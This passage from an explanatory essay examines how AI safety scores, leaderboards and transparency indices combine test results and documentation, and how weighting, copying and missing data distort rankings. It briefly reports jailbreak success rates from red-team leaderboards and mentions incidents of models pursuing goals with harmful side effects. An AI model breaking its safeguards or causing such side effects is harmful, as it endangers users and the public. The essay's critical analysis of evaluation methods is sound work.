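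The study also reports a much lower divergence rate, 7.2%, across all model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party. This presumably includes many pairs for which the parties had not published directly comparable scores. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because two websites will agree perfectly if one copies its figures from the other.

**Developers' reports contained 0.0% of the basic settings needed to rerun a test, and outsiders' reports contained 16.6%.** The comparison covers 180 model and benchmark pairs that both groups reported. For most tests, the required settings were only the maximum response length and the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Tests of agents required more settings.

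Across the whole collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one required setting. This figure measures how completely the settings were recorded, not whether the scores are accurate. Some developers may also have published the missing settings in places the repository's software didn't capture.

The median benchmark in the study had only 10.7% of the 28 documentation fields filled, or about three. The researchers had detailed, software-generated descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the low median may partly reflect the software's limited coverage. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's record, those with such a description were 93% complete, while the rest were 11% complete.

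Many of the same researchers had found a similar gap between developers and outsiders in November 2025. Reuel and colleagues scored reports on bias, privacy, environmental impact and other social effects from 0 to 3 for detail. A report scored 1 if it mentioned testing only vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to interpret the result. The invented card's 92% would get about a 2. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

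Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. A developer's report scored 0 on any topic it skipped. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of a particular topic, so few of them would score 0 on it. They also kept mainly peer-reviewed papers. The study didn't assess whether any of the tests were sound. Still, interviews with developers suggest the gap is real. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

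### One test, counted several times

Besides losing its context, a result can gain weight as it spreads. Suppose the invented index has ten equally weighted indicators, each scored out of 100. One is the result of the harmful-request test, another is whether the company tests for harmful answers at all, and another is whether it publishes its results. The same test earns credit on all three:

(92 + 100 + 100) / 10 = 29.2 points

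If the chatbot had handled only 40% of the requests safely, the company would still have received 24 points. A product that dangerous would have lowered the company's score by about five points out of 100.

An index of how open companies are should reward them for testing their products and publishing the results, because both are good practice. But someone who reads the total score as a measure of safety will count one test three times.

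The same thing happens when a rater finds the 92% in a model card, on a leaderboard and in a news article, and treats them as three sources that agree. In terms of the likelihood ratio (LR), the error is to use the first of these formulas when only the second is always valid:

New odds = old odds × LR(test) × LR(copy)

New odds = old odds × LR(test) × LR(copy, given the test)

The last term compares how often the copy would appear for safe and unsafe systems *that had the same test result*. The leaderboard's staff would copy the 92% whether or not the chatbot was safe, so the term is 1 and the copy adds no further evidence about safety.

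With the rates in the earlier example, a pass had a likelihood ratio of 95 / 30 and raised the probability of safety from 50% to 76%. A rater who counted the same pass three times, once for each place it appeared, would get odds of 31.8 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

If another organisation reruns the test with the same 200 requests, its result adds some evidence, unlike a copy of the first result, because it might discover that the grader was faulty or that the build was out of date. A rerun usually adds less than a test with new requests would, because it misses the same dangers as the original run if the 200 requests don't cover them.

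### Leaderboards that run every test themselves

A leaderboard's staff can avoid most of these losses by running every test themselves. They know which version they tested and who graded the answers, and they can give every model the same questions. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) did this in *HELM Safety*, which covered 24 models on five safety benchmarks, partly because developers who published safety results each tended to choose their own narrow set of benchmarks.

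A recent example is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. According to *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines versions of four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. A model that refused everything would score well if tested only on harmful requests, so the evaluators also send harmless ones. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals.

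The mean doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones (an invented weighting), a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 65% of harmless ones would score 85. So would a model that refused only 80% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones, even though it complied with four times as many harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark that Artificial Analysis adapted for the index, reports the two kinds of mistake separately. On its 100-point scales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for refusing harmless requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 and 1.4. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, but anyone who copies only the index score leaves them out.

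The safeguards also differ between the models on the list. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers apply. It runs models with downloadable weights on its own machines, without separate safety filters. This comparison fairly shows what a determined attacker could get from each model, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave out the filters. It is less useful to a hospital that plans to run a downloaded model behind a good filter.

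The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is debatable, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. Its launch article mentions recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, but the index leaves some risks, such as malicious use of tools by agents, for future versions. Although the tests are third-party, Artificial Analysis developed the underlying list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, some of which make models themselves.

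AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures whole systems instead of models alone. Its results apply only to particular hazard categories and uses, and MLCommons warns that no evaluation can guarantee safety. MLCommons plans to add more languages, more hazards, and systems that handle images or other media. A "Very Good" rating doesn't show how a system would behave in a language the test doesn't cover.

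Other organisations concentrate on attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, writes its own benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. In November 2026 it reported that a jailbreak attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

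Gray Swan specifies that these are the chances of success within one attempt. An attacker who made 20 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, would succeed at least once 69% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who copied the percentages without the words "within one attempt" would make both models look much harder to break than they are.

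## What averaging does to test scores and document scores

Most composite scores are weighted averages. If T is a system's test score out of 100, D is its document score out of 100, and wT and wD are weights that add up to 1, the composite score is:

S = wT × T + wD × D

Suppose a rater gives tests a weight of 0.6 and documents 0.4, because tests seem more important. System A safely handles half of the harmful requests in its test, and its developer's documents cover nearly everything on the rater's checklist. System B safely handles three-quarters of the requests, but its developer has published much less.

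| | Tests | Documents | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 50 | 95 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 95 = 68 |
| **System B** | 75 | 50 | 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50 = 65 |

A ranks first, although it fails twice as many tests as B and tests have the larger weight.

### How documents offset failed tests

This happens because averaging allows *compensation*, where a high value on one indicator offsets a low value on another. Documents have a weight of 0.4 and tests 0.6, so each extra document point makes up for two-thirds of a test point. A's 45-point lead on documents is therefore worth 30 test points, which is more than B's 25-point lead on tests.

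B would rank first if tests had more than 64% of the weight, but that threshold would differ for other pairs of systems. At 60%, a system that handles only 34% of requests safely but has perfect documents scores 60.4, while a system that handles every request safely scores 60 if its developer has published nothing. The rater would have to give tests more than 91% of the weight to ensure that documents could never offset a ten-point deficit on tests.

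Few raters choose weights by thinking about exchange rates. Some index makers ask experts to divide 100 tokens among the indicators according to their importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) calls this a vivid example of how people treat weights as measures of importance. In a weighted average, weights are rates of substitution, as the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also explain in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). A rater who decides that tests matter somewhat more than documents has also decided, perhaps without noticing, how many failed tests a good policy can offset.

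The exchange might be justified if A's documents reflected practices that made each failure less harmful, such as a fast response to incidents. But A fails twice as often as B, so these practices would have to halve the harm from each failure just for A to cause no more total harm than B.

A response plan is also worth more for a system that fails often than for one that never fails, but a weighted average gives it the same points in both cases. The OECD warns that adding up indicators assumes they don't interact. In its air pollution example, several acidifying gases together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Updating on the evidence, as in the earlier example of the buyer, doesn't trade test scores against document scores at a fixed rate.

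The same problem occurs outside AI safety. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, discusses software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can have a low overall error rate and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, an error that matters far more than a wrong letter in a paragraph of text.

### Printed weights and effective weights

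Compensation can mislead a reader comparing only two systems. When a rater scores many systems, the published weights can also be a poor guide to what determines the ranking. If all the systems score about the same on an indicator, it does little to separate them, whatever its weight.

An indicator's *effective weight* is the share of the differences between final scores that it accounts for:

effective weight = wi × cov(xi, S) / var(S)

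Here wi is the printed weight of indicator xi. The variance var(S) measures how spread out the final scores S are, and the covariance cov(xi, S) measures how much the indicator and the final score rise and fall together. The effective weights of all the indicators add up to 1.

Suppose the rater scores 40 systems. Their test scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and their document scores one of 20, and the two are uncorrelated. Each indicator then contributes its squared weight times its squared standard deviation to the variance of S:

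Tests: 0.6² × 4² = 5.76

Documents: 0.4² × 20² = 64

Documents' share: 64 / (5.76 + 64) = 92%

Documents have a stated weight of 40% but account for 92% of the variance in the scores. This could easily happen if most developers had trained their models to refuse the kinds of requests in a well-known test but differed widely in how much they published.

Letting document scores separate systems with similar test scores can be reasonable if the systems are about equally safe. But a narrow spread in test scores can hide large differences in behaviour. A system that scores 99 gives unsafe answers to 1% of the harmful requests, while one that scores 91 gives them to 9%, nine times as many. That 8-point gap in test scores becomes 4.8 points in the composite score. The developer of the worse system can make up the difference by gaining 12 document points, or three items on a 25-item checklist.

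Effective weights can even be negative. With these spreads, the tests' effective weight is negative if the correlation between test and document scores is below −0.3. Systems that do better on the tests then tend to have *lower* composite scores, because they lose more points for missing documents than they gain on the tests. Paruolo and colleagues consider negative shares hard to interpret and propose using the *main effect* instead, which is the proportion by which the variance of the composite scores would fall, on average, if one indicator could be held fixed. For the 40 systems, it gives the same 92%.

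In many published indices, the components' weights don't match their influence on the overall score. Paruolo and colleagues examined the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranked countries using four indicators with weights from 11% to 33%. All four had about equal influence, and they describe weights in such cases as "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights of two-sevenths. Holding one constant would have reduced the variance of the index by about two-thirds, while holding the other constant would have reduced it by less than a tenth.

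A common remedy is to *standardise* the indicators, rescaling each one to have a standard deviation of 1. For the 40 systems, this would give tests an effective weight of 69% and documents 31%, not the intended 60% and 40%, because the weights enter the variance as squares. Printed weights of about 55% and 45% would produce the intended split. Standardising also magnifies chance differences. If every system had a true score of 95 and the rater sent each one 200 requests, the test scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from luck alone, and standardising would stretch these differences as if they were real.

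With three or more indicators, correlations can give equally weighted indicators unequal influence on the score, even after standardising. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has a main effect of 66%, compared with 23% for publications. The same would happen to a safety score with one indicator for tests and two for documents, if companies that publish one document tend to publish the other.

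*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives an algebraic correction that uses the correlations between all the indicators to make each one contribute exactly its intended share. A safety rater using it would have to recalculate whenever a new system changed the correlations. Such corrections may also require negative weights, which take points away for good performance. When Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give the indicators in five real indices their stated importance, four of the indices needed some negative weights.

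### Other ways to combine the two scores

Raters can replace the weighted average with another formula to limit how much a high score offsets a low one. The choice of formula changes which of the two systems ranks first, even with the same scores and weights.

| Method | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 68.0 | 65.0 | A |
| Weighted geometric mean | 64.6 | 63.8 | A |
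| Weighted harmonic mean | 61.7 | 62.5 | B |
| Minimum | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| Weighted vote | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |

The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores instead of adding them. For A it is 50^0.6 × 95^0.4. A very low score pulls the result down sharply. In an OECD example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 6 on all four, but its geometric mean is 2.14 instead of 6. The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a high score on one component would make up less for a low score on another.

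Switching to the geometric mean doesn't help B, because a score of 50 isn't low enough to be penalized much. The geometric mean depends on ratios, and A's document score is 1.9 times B's, while B's test score is only 1.5 times A's. A stays ahead even though documents have the smaller weight.

The *harmonic mean* penalises low scores more heavily. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small AI models that interpret images, combines seven equally weighted scores this way so that each model's weakest areas have the most influence on its total. For the invented systems, the weighted version is 1 / (0.6/T + 0.4/D), and it puts B first by less than a point. If B's document score were 48 instead of 50, A would be first again. A rater who adopts the harmonic mean to stop good documents from hiding bad test results will also penalise a well-tested system for thin documents. For B, one more document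 point now raises the total as much as 1.5 more test points.

Taking the *minimum* of the two scores goes further in the same direction. Both systems get 50, because B's result now depends only on its weaker document score. B's developer could raise its test score from 75 to 100 without changing the result.

Using the minimum score is easier to defend when the scores being compared measure the same thing. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present the Systemic Risk Index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The index rates models using 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks. They reword each item in several ways and also place it in a simulated deployment, with made-up documents and conversation history. Readers can choose between an average over all these versions and a worst-case score, which averages the model's lowest score on each item. Across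 18 models, the worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages, and some models changed rank.

That minimum is the lowest score among answers to versions of one request, all graded by one criterion. An attacker could exploit a model that refuses a request but complies with a rephrased version, so there is good reason to count the worst version. There is no similar reason to think that a system is only as safe as the lower of its test score and its developer's document score.

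The OECD also describes methods that work like a vote. The rater compares two systems on each indicator, and the better one receives that indicator's weight. Here the weights do measure importance, and B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But with only two indicators, the one with more weight decides every comparison, so a system that scored 76 on tests and 0 on documents would also beat B. The OECD therefore advises giving no indicator more than half the weight. A rater who is content to use documents only to break ties could rank the systems by their tests and explain that, without a composite score.

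Other raters keep the average but add a minimum requirement. For instance, *AgentAudit* (2026), a trust score for AI agents, caps the total at 30 if any of three critical components scores below 30.

### Grades, percentages and checklists on one scale

All these formulas take the 50s and 95s as given, but a document score often begins as a reviewer's judgement in words. Suppose the reviewer called A's documents "strong" and B's "basic", and the rater turned these into 95 and 50. The rater could just as reasonably have turned "basic" into 60, and B would then have scored 69 and ranked first.

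Grades like these form an *ordinal* scale, which shows their order but not the size of the steps between them. Any conversion to numbers that keeps the order fits the grades equally well, so if two such conversions produce averages that rank the systems differently, the grades don't support either ranking. Safety benchmarks that grade the severity of harm from 1 to 5 or from A to F have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues found that it is often unclear whether adjacent levels represent equal increases in harm.

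Converting numbers to grades also loses information. The Systemic Risk Index shows a letter beside each number, using 15 bands from F- to A+. In one version of its table, a company gets a B+ for its score of 73.5 but a B for its 73.3 in one risk category. Another company's 67.5 is also a B. Averaging the letters instead of the numbers would turn the 0.2-point gap between the first two scores into a full grade step and erase the 5.8-point gap between the two Bs.

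Percentages share a range from 0 to 100, but they don't necessarily measure the same unit. One point on the test is one harmful request in every hundred, while one point on a 25-item checklist is a quarter of an item, and the rater decided what the items were. If the rater splits a requirement that a company meets into two, the company's percentage rises even though the company has changed nothing. Even within tests, equal changes in score may not mean equal changes in harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

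Some raters rescale each indicator so that the worst system in the list gets 0 and the best gets 100. This is called *min-max* normalisation, and it makes each system's score depend on the others in the list. If A and B are the only systems, A gets 0 for tests and 100 for documents, and B gets the reverse:

System A: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40

System B: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

Now the rater adds system C, which scores 25 on tests and 70 on documents. A's test score of 50 is halfway between C's 25 and B's 75, so it becomes 50 after rescaling:

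System A: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70

System B: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

A and B swapped ranks because a third system scored lower than both on tests. Fixed endpoints would prevent this, but they would also restore the original rate at which document points offset test points.

### One margin of error for two kinds of uncertainty

Test scores and document scores are also uncertain for different reasons. Suppose B's test score of 75 came from 200 requests. Another 200 of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, and the 95% sampling margin of error is about 6 points. B's document score of 50 is the average of two reviewers' scores, 35 and 65. The reviewers read the same policy but disagreed about whether "senior staff review all major releases" commits the company to anything.

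A rater might combine the two uncertainties into one margin. The sampling error contributes 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points, and half the gap between the reviewers contributes 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. Adding them in the way that suits independent random errors gives:

√(3.6² + 6²) = 7.0

The rater prints "65 ± 7". The meaning of the 7 is unclear because it combines a 95% margin with half the difference between two reviewers' scores. A thousand more test requests would not settle the reviewers' disagreement, but a reader would probably assume that the whole margin comes from chance and that more testing would reduce it.

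The separate figures are more informative. B scores 59 on the stricter reviewer's reading and 71 on the more generous one. The higher score would put B ahead of A if both reviewers gave A's documents 95. The ranking therefore depends on what the policy commits the company to, and someone could ask the company to clarify that.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found an acknowledgement of uncertainty in 198 of them (94%), though usually only in a disclaimer. They distinguish uncertainty about the evaluator's judgement from uncertainty about which items were sampled and whether the model would behave the same way again. They argue that when demographic groups consistently disagree about how harmful something is, the disagreement is "signal, not noise", because it shows whose values the measure reflects. Averaging the groups' ratings and adding a margin of error would hide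 the disagreement.

Even a carefully explained score may leave readers unsure of its limits. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored their index. Twenty reported understanding what the displayed score represented, but only ten reported understanding what it did not represent. The sample was small and not random, and the survey did not test whether people's understanding was correct.

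### What the score rewards

A published score can also influence what developers do. A developer that wants a higher score has a reason to spend money where each dollar raises the overall score most. The gain per dollar is an indicator's weight multiplied by the number of points a dollar adds to that indicator.

Suppose B's developer has $100,000 to spend. It could raise the test score by 2 points with further safety training, or raise the document score by 20 points by paying a small team to write policies and reports.

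| | Gain on the indicator | Gain in the composite score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety training** | 2 points | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 66.2 |
| **Documents** | 20 points | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 73 |

Spending on documents would put B ahead of A, but spending on safety training would not. A geometric mean would strengthen B's incentive to spend on documents, because its document score is lower than its test score. B's overall score would rise by 9.2 points for the documents and 1.0 for the training. For A, whose test score is the lower one, the geometric mean makes safety training more attractive than the simple average would. The OECD observes that a geometric mean gives countries a greater incentive than a simple average to improve in areas where they score low, but the benefit for safety depends on which area that is.

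Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, analyse this kind of incentive with a model that economists originally developed for employees with several tasks. In their version, someone designs a benchmark and publishes the weights of its items, and an AI lab then decides how to spend its effort. The lab puts more effort into an activity if it raises heavily weighted items and if it is cheap. For a benchmark with a single item, the best weight for society is:

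v = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is the social value of a point on the item, x is how easily effort improves it, s is how noisy the measurement is, and r is how much the lab dislikes risk. If the item is easy to improve and precisely measured, its best weight is close to its social value. Noise lowers that weight, because a cautious lab needs a larger reward to invest in something that may not show up in its score.

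When the formula is applied separately to tests and documents, the weight on each never exceeds the social value of a point, so documents don't get a large weight just because they are easy to improve. But the formula does give some support for including them. Suppose a test point is worth ten times as much to society as a document point, and noise halves the best weight for tests but barely changes the one for documents. Tests should then have about five times the weight of documents, rather than ten.

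Haupt and colleagues apply their model to benchmarks of general ability, not to safety scores. Using small models trained in different ways, they estimate that the cheapest way to improve an item is training on example answers for about half of the items, reinforcement learning for about a third, and more pretraining for 14%. Even an average that weights every item equally would therefore favour some kinds of work over others. They also assume that the lab cares only about its score and its costs. Real developers have customers, regulators and their own views about safety, so the incentive may be weaker in practice.

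Raters may also favour documents. A rater can read every company's website, while tests cost money and may need access that the company refuses. Some index makers give more weight to indicators with reliable data and broad coverage. The OECD cautions that this favours readily available information and penalises information that is harder to measure.

A defender of mixed scores could reply that they are partly meant to draw developers towards documents. If a score leads a company to publish its test settings, its incident reports and the name of the person who can block a release, outsiders have more to check and the company has promises to keep. Twenty document points might do more good than two test points, particularly if the company had previously published nothing.

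This defence is strongest when a company can't earn the points by writing alone. A company needs a way to record incidents before it can publish monthly counts, and it has to run a test properly and keep records before it can publish enough detail for outsiders to rerun it. Raters could improve their checklists by asking, for each item, what a company would have to do besides write the document. If the $100,000 would otherwise have paid for safety training, the defence holds only if the documents do more good than the training would have.

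If the incentive works and nearly every developer publishes good documents, the ranking will also depend less on the documents. Suppose the standard deviation of document scores among the 40 systems falls from 20 points to 4, the same as for tests. The documents' effective weight then falls from 92% to 31%. But the average composite score will have risen by several points, even if no system has become safer.

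## How ratings handle evidence that is missing

A weighted average needs a number for every indicator, and raters often don't have one. A developer might publish a thorough safety policy while nobody publishes a test of its chatbot. The rater then has a blank cell, which could mean any of four things.

| | What happened | What the rater should enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested and failed** | Someone ran the test and the system did badly, but the rater's table shows only passes | The low score |
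| **Not tested** | Nobody ran the test | No score until someone runs it |
| **Tested but not published** | The developer has a result and kept it private | No score, with a note that a result exists |
| **Not applicable** | The test doesn't suit the system, like an image test for a chatbot that handles only text | Nothing, and the test shouldn't count |

Outsiders often can't tell why evidence is missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave only four of 13 AI developers credit for evaluating their main model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. The other nine may have run no evaluation, kept the results private, or published them late. Google was one of the nine. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company was slow to release a model card for Gemini 2.5, so it may have missed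 the credit because it published late.

### One blank cell, four scores

Suppose a system has a document score of 90 and no test score, and the rater gives tests a weight of 0.6 and documents 0.4. The documents contribute 0.4 × 90 = 36 points. The rest of the score depends on how the rater treats the missing test score.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as zero** | 0.6 × 0 + 36 | 36 |
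| **Drop it and use only the documents** | 36 / 0.4 | 90 |
| **Fill in 65, the average of the tested systems** | 0.6 × 65 + 36 | 75 |
| **Report the possible range** | 0.6 × 0 + 36 to 0.6 × 100 + 36 | 36 to 96 |

Counting a missing test result as zero assumes the system would have failed every request, which is unlikely for any chatbot with some safety training.

A rater who drops the blank doesn't make up a number, but in effect assumes that the system would do as well on tests as its developer does on paperwork. An untested system with a document score of 90 gets 90 overall, the same as if it had handled 90% of the test requests safely. It would outrank a system that handled 95% of requests safely but had a document score of 80, and so scored 89 overall. Dropping the blank is the right rule when a test doesn't apply, because there is no unknown result to guess.

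Filling in a missing test score with the average assumes that the untested system is like the tested ones. That would be reasonable if the tested systems had been chosen at random.

The only assumption behind the range is that the missing score is between 0 and 100. The range is 60 points wide because tests have 60% of the weight, so the rater can't tell whether this system is better or worse than a tested one that scored 66. A rater with relevant evidence, such as a test of the previous version, could justify a narrower range.

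### Why blanks are rarely random

Developers decide which of their own results to publish, and how a rater fills in missing scores can affect that decision. Suppose five developers know that their chatbots would score 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 on a test, an average of 65. The rater replaces any missing score with the average of the published ones. The two developers below 65 do better by withholding their results, which raises the published average to 75. The developer with 65 now gains by withholding too, which raises the average to 80, so the developer with 75 does the same. Only the 85 is still published, so the rater gives all five chatbots 85.

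Real developers don't know their scores so exactly and care about things besides ratings, so the process would probably stop earlier. But if developers with poor results are more likely to keep them private, the missing scores are still lower on average than the published ones, and filling in the published average makes the developers who withheld theirs look too good.

Developers seem to be selective about what they publish. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 had published evaluations of what their models can do, while four got credit for evaluations of risk. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits.

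But companies also withhold information for reasons that have little to do with how safe their models are. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic cited proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. If developers of safe systems withhold results nearly as often as developers of unsafe ones, silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a buyer can learn very little from it.

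Evidence can also be missing because outsiders lack access to a model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run any test on it, including tests with the safeguards removed. Outsiders can send requests to a closed model through its developer's service, but they need the developer's permission for deeper tests.

Suppose an open model and a closed one would both score 80 on an ordinary test and 40 on a test without safeguards. Outsiders run both tests on the open model, and its average is 60. They can run only the ordinary test on the closed model. If the rater drops the blank, the closed model scores 80 and looks safer. If the rater counts the blank as zero, it scores 40 and looks more dangerous. (The test without safeguards arguably matters more for the open model, since anyone who downloads it can remove them, but that isn't what produces either gap.)

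Hands-on tests may be available even when documents are missing. Alibaba earned none of the five points for disclosing risks and risk evaluations of its Qwen 3 model, but the model's weights are public, so outsiders can test it without Alibaba's help.

### What moved the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which developers build other products. A company gets one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100. The average score rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, and the researchers changed how they filled in companies' entries with each edition.

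| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies scored** | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| **Who gathered the information** | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| **Indicators** | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |
| **Average score** | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |

For the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers searched each company's website for set keywords and read the first ten Google results for each search. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports covering every indicator, and the companies could include information they had never published before.

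*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the average score, or about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. Transparency improved because anyone can now read the information, but those points don't show that the companies changed how they built or tested their models. Many of the zeros from 2023 presumably reflected information that the companies had but hadn't published.

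The other seven points or so could have come from newer models, from different companies, or from public information that the 2023 search had missed. The change of companies probably explains little, because the scores of the eight companies in both editions rose by 19 points on average.

A blank can also mean that the developer published something and the rater didn't find it. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information for six companies themselves, and they also had an AI agent do the same search. For the average company, the agent found relevant information the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on eight.

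The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Readers can use the scores published by Wan and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues to separate the companies into groups.

| | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seven companies that wrote their own reports both years** | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| **Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own only in 2024** | 53.0 | 32.0 |
| **Five companies scored only in 2024** | 62.6 | – |
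| **Four companies scored only in 2025** | – | 21.5 |
| **All companies** | 57.9 | 40.7 |

Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points on average. The other 11 points of the 17-point fall came from replacing five fairly open companies with four secretive ones.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times fell by only two points on average, but IBM rose by 31 points and Meta fell by 29. Many of the indicators had also become stricter, so a company that was exactly as open as before could lose points. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

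Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, had replaced an open-weight flagship model with a closed one.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the indicators, the companies, the reporting method and the companies' disclosures may all have contributed to the fall. They control for the change in companies but don't estimate how much each of the others contributed. Stanford HAI also mentions the new criteria in its article, but mentions only the decline in the headline. The evidence supports the narrower claim that several major developers now disclose less than they did, while IBM and Writer disclose more.

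Who writes a company's report may affect its score a great deal. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. A company can reveal private information in its own report, but companies that refuse to write one may also be more secretive. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as released weights or terms of use. The self-reporting companies earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. The second group seems less open, but the gap is much smaller when the researchers can find everything themselves.

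Companies can also be entirely missing from the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers scored six of the companies that didn't submit one, chosen for their importance, and left out ten others. Microsoft and Nvidia declined and have no 2025 score, while xAI also submitted no report but received a 14. If the ten missing companies had averaged 25, like the six scored without reports, the overall average would have been 34.

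### Zero points for silence

Counting non-disclosure as zero makes sense in a transparency index because the index measures disclosure. If a company hasn't said who evaluated its model, the researchers already have the evidence they need to score its transparency on that point.

The scoring rules also give points to companies for disclosing bad practices, as a measure of transparency should. Under the rules that *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* set out for the first two editions, a developer that reported having no restrictions on its model's behaviour could earn three points, one each for disclosing the policy, how it was enforced and how it fit with the rules for users. The developer could earn five more by reporting that it had no policy for protecting user data, put no limits on its own use of that data, didn't monitor how people used the model, offered no redress for harm, and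 gave no guidance on responsible use.

A developer that had all these protections but never mentioned them would get none of the eight points. That score is correct as a measure of transparency, but using the same points to measure safety would rank the two developers in the wrong order.

The rule is a problem even for developers that have done nothing wrong. Several companies asked the researchers to mark some indicators "Not Applicable" because of their business model, but each indicator could score only 0 or 1. Three companies that said they used no outside workers to prepare training data were given credit on the labour indicators. Bommasani and colleagues report that the average labour score was 50% with these companies and 36% without them, so companies to which the questions barely applied raised the average by 14 percentage points.

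Open-weight developers had the opposite problem with *mitigations* (measures to reduce a model's risks). They often lost points because they hadn't explicitly stated that they applied none. Developers that apply strong mitigations but keep them secret also get a zero, though a safety rater would want to distinguish the two groups.

Asking companies directly can fill some of these gaps. Wan and colleagues note that 16 companies had promised the White House that they would protect their models' weights from theft, but at the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing it. In the 2025 index, which covered a partly different group, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures. Some did so for the first time in response to the index, so their earlier silence didn't mean that they had no security.

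### A lowest grade for inadequate access

A rater can give missing evidence its own grade instead of a number. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which independent assessors interview the people responsible for an AI system and examine its data, code and results. They then give the system one of four ratings.

1. The assessors had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
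2. They had adequate access, and the system falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but not best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The assessors grade 41 topics, such as monitoring and data collection, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", considering both the team's process and the outcome. If they can't rate a topic because they lack access, the whole system gets a 1. If they can rate every topic and at least one is "Lagging", the system gets a 2, even if all 41 are. A company that did excellent work on 40 topics but refused access to the last would therefore rank below one that did badly on all of them.

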